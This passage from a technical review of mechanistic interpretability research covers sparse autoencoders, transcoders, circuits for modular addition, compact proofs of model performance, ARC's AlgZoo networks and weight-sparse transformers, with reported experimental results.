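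But the transcoder's result also shows that a dictionary can reproduce a layer's outputs almost perfectly without finding the layer's units, even when it has exactly the right form and size to find them. With eight active features, the transcoder left only about 1% of the layer's output unexplained, yet its average similarity was 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Its match for the input vectors, which determine when a neuron is active, was worse, at 0.564. These averages could mean that most vectors were half right, or that some were nearly perfect and others were missing, but in either case the transcoder did not find all of the layer's units.

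Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to test how superposition arises. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192-neuron layer, with an error of about 8%. Each original neuron's influence was concentrated in about 20 of the new neurons, and each new neuron combined about 150 of the originals. One new neuron responded to four unrelated patterns, including words for body parts and expressions of time. The smaller layer is more compact by number of weights, but the larger one has fewer active units per input and is the one people can interpret.

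For 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of fewer than 50 neurons could keep at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its expected next word, and the median size was 12. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror". But removing those three from the full model left "mirror" with about 90% of its original probability, so there was redundancy here too, and other neurons could produce the same word without them.

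### From tiny networks to language models

These experiments show that a description can match a network's outputs and still get its mechanism wrong, but they can't measure how often this happens in large models. The Boolean CLT had 64 features for 16 inputs, enough to store a separate answer for each one. No CLT could do this for every possible text, so a CLT trained on a large model may have to keep more of the intermediate steps. But size can also make the problem worse, since Méloux and colleagues found more competing explanations in larger networks.

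The Sparse Transformer is closer to a real language model but still far simpler. Its neurons mostly capture wording, characters' states and storytelling conventions, and Korznikov and colleagues say it lacks abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world. More fundamentally, we know its units because a rule forces its MLPs to use eight neurons at a time, while an ordinary model may have no such list of true vectors for a dictionary to recover.

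Researchers have begun to look for rival circuits in pre-trained language models, with mixed results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* obtained many different circuits in GPT-2 small by varying the search settings, such as the type of intervention and the rule for removing connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found different circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but they were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

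Whether a circuit is unique may depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of each small group of neurons that appeared responsible for an answer, in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

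## Small trained networks taken apart completely

Nobody knows in advance what mechanism a network will learn through ordinary training, but if the network is small enough, researchers can try to explain all of it. A popular test case is modular addition, which is like addition on a clock face, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition. It places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues then found, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), that a very similar network can get the same answers in another way. They named the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza.

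Both methods begin by turning each number $a$ into a point on a circle:

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the number at which counting starts again (59 in these experiments), and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. With $p=12$ and $k=1$, the points are arranged like the hours on a clock. Trained networks usually have several circles with different frequencies.

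The Clock adds the two angles using standard identities:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb$$

The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest for the right answer. The trigonometric identities multiply quantities that depend on $a$ by quantities that depend on $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input.

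The Pizza starts by averaging the two points, which requires no multiplication:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 are at 300 and 90 degrees, and their average lies in the direction of 15 degrees. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their average lies at 195 degrees, on the opposite side of the same line. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. A network can double an angle $t$ with the approximation

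$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$$

and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value, as in Olah's toy layer. The Pizza's score for the answer $c$ is then

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The first factor, the distance of the average from the centre, causes the Pizza's main weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 4 and 10 are exactly opposite each other, so their average is the centre, which has no direction. The average of 1 and 7 is also the centre, although their sum is different. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. A network can make up for this by using several circles, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

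Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, which could only add its inputs together. Both got every sum right, so their answers alone could not show whether they used the same method. But the score that the constant-attention network gave the right answer depended strongly on $a-b$, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the other network's score did not.

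If a network uses only the average of the two points, a small change to either point has the same effect on the scores. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$, and the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

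Among networks with intermediate amounts of attention, the algorithm changed sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as attention increased, and some networks may use the Clock on one circle and the Pizza on another. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had clear circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

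### From a list of neurons to an integral

Even in the Pizza algorithm, one step remained unexplained. Zhong and colleagues knew that the MLP doubles the angle, but only because they had run it on every pair of numbers. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the MLP's 512 neurons do this together.

Almost every neuron works mainly at one frequency. Its response to the input is a cosine wave with the negative half cut off by the ReLU, shifted by an angle $\phi$ that differs from neuron to neuron. Its effect on the scores is another cosine wave, shifted by almost exactly $2\phi$. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the area is

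$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\frac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the distance factor. This one formula replaces a separate description of each neuron's contribution.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. When they calculated a guarantee from the weights, without trying every input, they could prove only that the error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. This bound is still informative, since an error of 100% would make the formula useless, but it is far above the true error. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel, but they had no quick way to calculate by how much.

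In 100 of the 151 networks trained, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. Within this group, the integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the combinations of network and frequency. The explanation therefore covers a large share of networks trained this way, but not all.

The scores also held a surprise. Although the MLP carries out the Pizza's steps, the Clock formula fitted the network's overall scores better, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the Pizza formula. The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

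$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

This term is positive when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weak. If this term is half as strong as the main term, the factor in front of $\cos w(a+b-c)$ stays between 0.5 and 0.75 instead of ranging from 0 to 1. The scores then hardly depend on $a-b$, as in the Clock. Someone who judged the network only by which formula fits its scores would identify the wrong mechanism.

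### One algorithm at a coarser level

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms depends on the level of detail, as with the two versions of Euclid's method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, a whole number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, 10 is the only such number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

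A neuron with a single frequency narrows down the answer in a similar but less exact way. When it is active, it raises the scores of a group of numbers that are neighbours on its circle, including the right answer. Neurons at another frequency raise the scores of a different group, because their circle has the numbers in a different order. When the network adds up all the scores, the right answer has the highest total.

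McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$. For $p=59$, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. This is consistent with the networks of Yip and colleagues, most of which had three to five main frequencies. McCracken and colleagues also found the predicted pattern in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers.

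Modular addition maps two positions on a circle to a third. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that different architectures may split this map into different intermediate steps.

The two methods still respond differently to interventions. Suppose a researcher sets the point for $b$ to zero. In the ideal Clock, every product becomes zero and no answer is favoured. In the ideal Pizza, the average is half of $E_a$, and doubling its angle gives $2a$, so with $a=3$ the network would answer 6. The shared description therefore explains why the networks get the right answers, but it is too coarse to predict the effects of this change.

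The unified account also assumes that each neuron has one frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how this can happen in two-layer networks: several frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the random starting weights determine which one wins. But Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, gives cases in which a network with one neuron does not settle on a single frequency.

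### Using proofs to measure understanding

Yip and colleagues took the idea of a guarantee from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it performs well without testing it on every input. A shorter proof, meaning roughly one that takes less computation to check, requires more understanding.

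Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. When a number increases by one, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
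|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its parts and test far fewer sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the known mechanism to avoid most combinations | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the parts | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The first proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and gives its exact accuracy. The second considers only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Because attention takes a weighted average, the network is right on a sequence if it is right on all of these simpler sequences that use only its numbers and have the same largest and last number. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

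The third proof is 16 times shorter than the second, but the guarantee falls to 70%. It considers some parts of the network separately and assumes the worst for each, even if those worst cases could never occur together. The proofs in the last two rows are the same length, but one guarantees twice as much because it uses a better understanding of the network, namely that some quantities barely change with certain inputs.

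Shorter proofs also describe the network's internals less accurately. Some treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. This is nearly true, because the pattern that represents size is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, but the proof still has to allow for errors the weaker patterns might cause. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantees were better for networks with a more dominant size pattern.

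The greatest difficulty was noise from simplifying the weights. Attention scores come from several tables of weights multiplied together, and simplifying each table separately leaves a small error in each. In practice these errors do not build up much, but Gross and colleagues could not explain why. They therefore had to assume in their proof that the errors combine in the worst possible way, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation. If so, a compact description could be accurate even though no compact proof of its accuracy exists.

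### Forty bits for ten parameters

ARC tests understanding in a similar way but accepts estimates instead of proofs. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which appeared in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number $x_t$ at a time and update a set of hidden neurons $h$:

$$h_{t+1}=\text{ReLU}\left(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\right)$$

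After the last number, a further table of weights turns the hidden neurons' values into a score for each position.

The simplest of these networks has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. Its lists contain only two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it only has to find the smaller one. It gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version, with all weights equal to 1 or −1, that is never wrong. Its hidden neurons end up as

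$$\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$$

so whichever one is active shows which number is smaller.

In the trained network, the difference between the two scores is $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and their values depend on which of six regions of the plane the input is in. In four regions, knowing whether $a_0$ or $a_1$ is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. The other two regions contain the line $x_0=x_1$, so $a_0$ and $a_1$ must be almost equal there. They are equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$, and the remaining difference gives an error rate of about 1 in $2\pi\times 2^{11}$, or 1 in 13,000.

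ARC scored this explanation with surprise accounting, which adds the bits of coincidence an explanation uses to the bits it leaves unexplained:

- The signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of the four weights in $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size, add 14 bits.
- Which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger in each of four regions adds 4 bits.
- The near-equality of $a_0$ and $a_1$ in the other two regions adds 22 bits, or 11 for each region.

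The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left unexplained. At 32 bits per parameter, the weights take 320 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make $a_0$ and $a_1$ nearly equal.

This method checks every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. The next network has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, takes lists of three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC needed approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Estimating the accuracy this way was about as efficient as running the network on random lists. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it was about the previous one. The analysis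 again led to a better hand-built network, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

### The 432-parameter network

The third network has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, and it takes lists of ten numbers as input. It is 95.3% accurate, and ARC does not fully understand it.

Some of the neurons have clear roles. Neuron 2 stores roughly the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if all were negative), and neuron 4 stores the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. For the list 3, 5, 4, their values are 0 and 3 after the first number, 3 and 2 after the second, and 5 and 0 after the third. At every step they add up to the largest number so far, as in the formula $\max(a,b)=b+\text{ReLU}(a-b)$, where $a$ is the latest number and $b$ is the largest before it.

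Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neurons 1 and 6 each find the largest number so far, leaving out one recent number, and subtract the latest number from it. Leaving out a number usually doesn't change the maximum, but leaving out the largest gives the second-largest, which makes these neurons useful for the task.

ARC extended the idea by hand to build a network that calculates all ten of these leave-one-out maxima. This network is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained network, but it needs 22 hidden neurons instead of 16, and most of the trained neurons have no known counterpart in it. It therefore shows that ARC understands one way to solve the problem, but not that ARC understands how the trained network solves it. Eleven of the trained network's 16 neurons remain largely unexplained, and most of those have many more connections than the five that ARC worked out. Even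 for those five, ARC has not determined how much the approximations matter.

ARC therefore posted a challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Readers soon made partial progress. One found that four neurons follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in their activations, but the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce it and had not looked at ten of the other neurons.

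Another reader, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups, including "comparators" and "wave neurons". In Keane's account, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, and its position on the spiral indicates where in the list a number appeared. A smaller offset separates lists in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does. Keane wrote that there was more to understand. Much of the analysis also relies on measured patterns, while the challenge requires deriving them from the weights.

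No solution to the challenge appears to have been published. ARC's estimates beat sampling for wide networks with random weights, so in this respect a trained network with 432 parameters remains harder than a random one with many thousands.

### A challenge with no agreed pseudocode

An earlier public challenge, in 2023, raised the question of whether a trained network has a short description at all. A small transformer had learned to assign pairs of numbers between 0 and 112 to two classes. The organiser had generated the labels with a short secret program, and participants had to recover that program by studying the network.

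Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, explained the network as two learned filters. A pair of numbers is in class 1 if it passes both. They held the attention pattern fixed, so each filter is the sum of two looked-up values, one for each number. Each number has 113 possible values, so the two filters need 452 table entries. The description is still a table rather than a rule, but it is much shorter than a list of the labels for all 12,769 pairs.

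They argued that finding pseudocode for the learned function was not feasible, because the network seemed to label each point by interpolating from nearby training examples. The organiser accepted this as a solution, with a qualification. The labels had a short description, the program that produced them, but the network had only approximated that program, and its approximation could be more complicated.

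A later solver disagreed and thought the network contained a coherent algorithm. In a grid of the correct labels, with the first number selecting the row and the second the column, every row follows one of six patterns, such as all one class, or one class up to a cutoff and then the other. Four of the MLP's 1,024 neurons, chosen by hand, were enough to match the network's answers on 98.7% of pairs. But the network often put the cutoffs in slightly wrong places. The solver accepted that it might find them by interpolation, so the exact cutoffs may not have a short description, even though the general pattern does.

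### Networks trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train networks to be easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code, forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

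They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. To remove a part, they fixed it at its average value. At the same task performance, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well.

Gao and colleagues drew the whole circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on both single and double opening quotes, and another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type.

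A circuit for nested lists provided a more demanding test. The model must predict whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It does this by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and the average is higher inside a nested list. The model should therefore fail on long lists, where the same two brackets raise the average less. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused the sparse model to make the wrong prediction, as the explanation implied it would.

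But small circuits are not always faithful. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits that looked readable. But the search for small circuits also succeeded on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. Removing the rest of the network had produced a behaviour that the full network did not have.

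Parts also changed roles. One node was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the small circuit. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender worked equally well. Many of the circuits did that and were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences.

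Drori criticizes the search method, not sparse training. The criticism applies less to the bracket circuit, because Gao and colleagues tested that circuit's prediction about long lists on the full model. Drori set removed parts to zero instead of their average, and suspects that the average would have given more faithful but larger circuits, with around 100 nodes for pronouns.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found, without relying on finding circuits, that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which was not true of dense models.

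A sparse model that predicts text as well as an ordinary dense model shows that this level of performance doesn't require tangled circuits, but the dense model may still work differently. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing double-quoted text with a single quote rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but Gao and colleagues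 call the results preliminary. They also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

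## What dictionaries recover from language models

Nobody has a list of an ordinary language model's true units to check a dictionary against. Researchers can instead train a second dictionary in the same way and compare the two. If the features belong to the network, both dictionaries should contain them.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. The main experiment used the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the same text in the same order.

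The features of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used a standard algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, maximizing the average similarity of the pairs. They did this once for the encoder vectors, which determine when a feature is active, and once for the decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

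Only 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose also compared nine SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could tell active passages from inactive ones 86.5% of the time. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but a single training run evidently misses many features that people would find meaningful.

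Overlap depends on how the SAEs are trained. Longer training increased it, while more features, or more active features per input, reduced it. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than those that keep the $k$ largest activations, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found an overlap above 90%. The drop in overlap as dictionaries grow is still a bad sign, because larger dictionaries should overlap more if they were approaching a complete list of the network's features.

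The 2025 version of the paper attributes the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). The network could therefore have one true set of features that training usually fails to find. The experiment shows only that a feature's presence in one dictionary is weak evidence that the network has it.

### Larger dictionaries and divisible features

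*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs of different sizes. It calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones).

Stitching tests whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete by inserting features from a larger SAE into it. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature contains information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice, so the researcher can replace the smaller SAE's corresponding features with the new one instead of adding it.

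Smaller sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss some features altogether. In a comparison of eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, the SAE with 1,536 features had 657 with no close counterpart in the smallest SAE. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, reconstruction error was 22% higher than usual for the smallest SAE and 13% higher for the SAE that had the feature.

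The larger SAEs had a different problem, which was that some of their features each resembled several features of a smaller SAE. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe any coloured shape with two active features, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination, so a blue square needs only one active feature. Training for sparsity favours the larger dictionary, although the smaller one describes the same objects with fewer features in total.

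Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE described 49,152 features using 2,304 parts, with about four parts per feature. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. To test the results, they gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

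The parts explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The result also describes the dictionary's geometry, which does not show how the network computes. A network could store Einstein as a single unit and place it close to "scientist" because the two often lead to similar predictions. But the dictionary can be a list of basic units only if its features are not combinations, in which case the interpretable parts that the meta-SAE finds are misleading.

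### Comparisons with random networks and random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores show that a dictionary has found real features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the right number of features and sparsity.

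When every direction was equally common, an SAE that keeps only the 20 largest activations on each input recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic test, where a few directions were common and most were rare, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. The best design recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

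The next test used Gemma 2 2B, where the true directions are unknown. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first froze the decoder vectors at random values, and the second did the same with the encoder vectors. The third let training change the decoder vectors, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting vector.

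The third version came close to ordinary SAEs on every measure. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. In a test of causal editing, where the goal is to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

This third version is less random than it sounds. A vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its initial value and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that initial value. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the dictionary can still learn a great deal in training. The fully frozen versions, which are a stricter test, explained only 58% and 60% of the variance. They still scored about 0.6 for causal editing, and the version with random decoder vectors matched the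 ordinary SAE at detecting a concept from one feature at one sparsity setting. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual scores, not of SAEs in general, and did not test transcoders.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of similar size and trained SAEs on the randomized models. For the larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, these SAEs had interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for the trained models. The scores fell to near chance only when each word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

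A random network still maps the same word to similar activations, so an SAE can find features for single words, and these are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random models.

Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs on a trained Pythia model with 1 billion parameters did much better than SAEs on a random model on most tests that use labelled concepts, but worse on one. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the relations among SAE features in random networks had very little similarity to those in trained networks. Dictionaries therefore reflect what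 a network has learned, although an interpretability score alone does not show this.

### Features that match single neurons

A more direct test is to look for dictionary features among the network's own parts. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for 13 public transcoders in the study mentioned earlier, which compared pruned neurons with transcoders.

The models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

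$$a_i=\sigma(g_i)\,u_i,\qquad g_i=w^{\text{gate}}_i\cdot x,\qquad u_i=w^{\text{up}}_i\cdot x$$

The activation $a_i$ can be positive or negative. When it is large, the neuron responds mainly to one direction, which is $w^{\text{up}}_i+w^{\text{gate}}_i$ if $u_i$ is positive and $w^{\text{up}}_i-w^{\text{gate}}_i$ if $u_i$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

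A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. The usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the transcoders, these features form a distinct cluster. The figures below are for transcoders with 262,000 features, placed about two thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model.

| Model | Neurons in the layer | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Neuron features as a share of activations |
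|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features account for most activations because they are active more than ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary rises with model size partly because larger models have more neurons while the dictionary stays the same size. The largest model has 21,504 neurons and about 97,000 neuron features, so some neurons must match several features. Neuron features are much less common in early layers.

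Shabalin and Piotrowski then repeated the test of Paulo and Belrose by training pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

| Features in each transcoder | Features that recur | Neuron features | Neuron features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About 90% of neuron features recur in transcoders of every size. Of the other features, about 9% recur in the smallest transcoder and 1% in the largest. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only about doubles the number of recurring features. That number levels off near 20,480, which is the number of neurons if each is counted once for each sign.

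The Jacobians show a similar pattern. The cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's is about 0.3. It is also about 0.3 with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with all the other features together. So in the late layers, the part of a transcoder most clearly faithful to the network mostly reproduces neurons that a researcher could have read from the weights.

There are good reasons not to conclude that neurons are the only true units. A Jacobian similarity of 0.3 is low, so even the whole transcoder misses much of how the layer responds to small changes. A cosine of 0.6 is also a loose match, since it allows an angle of 53 degrees. In transcoders with a different sparsity rule, many features recur without matching any neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate what those features are.

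The starting point of training also affects the result. In the main experiments, features that matched no neuron often stayed close to their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder vectors to neuron directions, the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Two very different dictionaries can therefore satisfy the training objective equally well.

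Some neuron features clearly affect the network's performance. Llama 3.1 8B does much of its addition with 28 neurons in one layer. The transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined have features that match these neurons, and removing those features' contributions lowered the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Where neurons do better and where transcoders do

Keeping only the most active neurons preserves the model's predictions poorly. With a trained linear correction, this method beats transcoders on KL divergence but does worse on reconstruction.

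The two scores disagree because reconstruction error weights every direction equally, while KL divergence measures only changes in the next-token prediction. Suppose a layer outputs (3, 4), and later layers use only the first number. Replacing the output with (3, 0) gives a squared error of 16 but leaves the prediction unchanged, while replacing it with (2, 4) gives an error of only 1 but changes the prediction. Removing thousands of weakly active neurons can similarly produce a large error in directions that have little effect on the prediction.

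The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear correction partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct. Google's transcoders also did better than pruned neurons on a score for attribution graphs, at the numbers of active features that researchers normally use.

Transcoders have a clearer advantage with specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the transcoder feature and the single neuron that best detected it. When they checked the text on which each chosen unit was most active, the transcoder feature was responding to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. The neurons still had an average detection score of 0.988 out of 1, so they carried some information about the phrases, but they mainly responded to other things.

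A transcoder can also separate meanings that a neuron mixes. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that each have several meanings, and the transcoder combines small groups of neurons into cleaner features for the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features. A transcoder could also create a feature for a phrase just because the phrase is common, much as Olah's toy transcoder memorised a repeated input.

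In newer models, neurons may capture more of these phrases. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs and uses only a few for each token. Its neurons matched the right phrase in 20.1% of cases.

### Circles and curves

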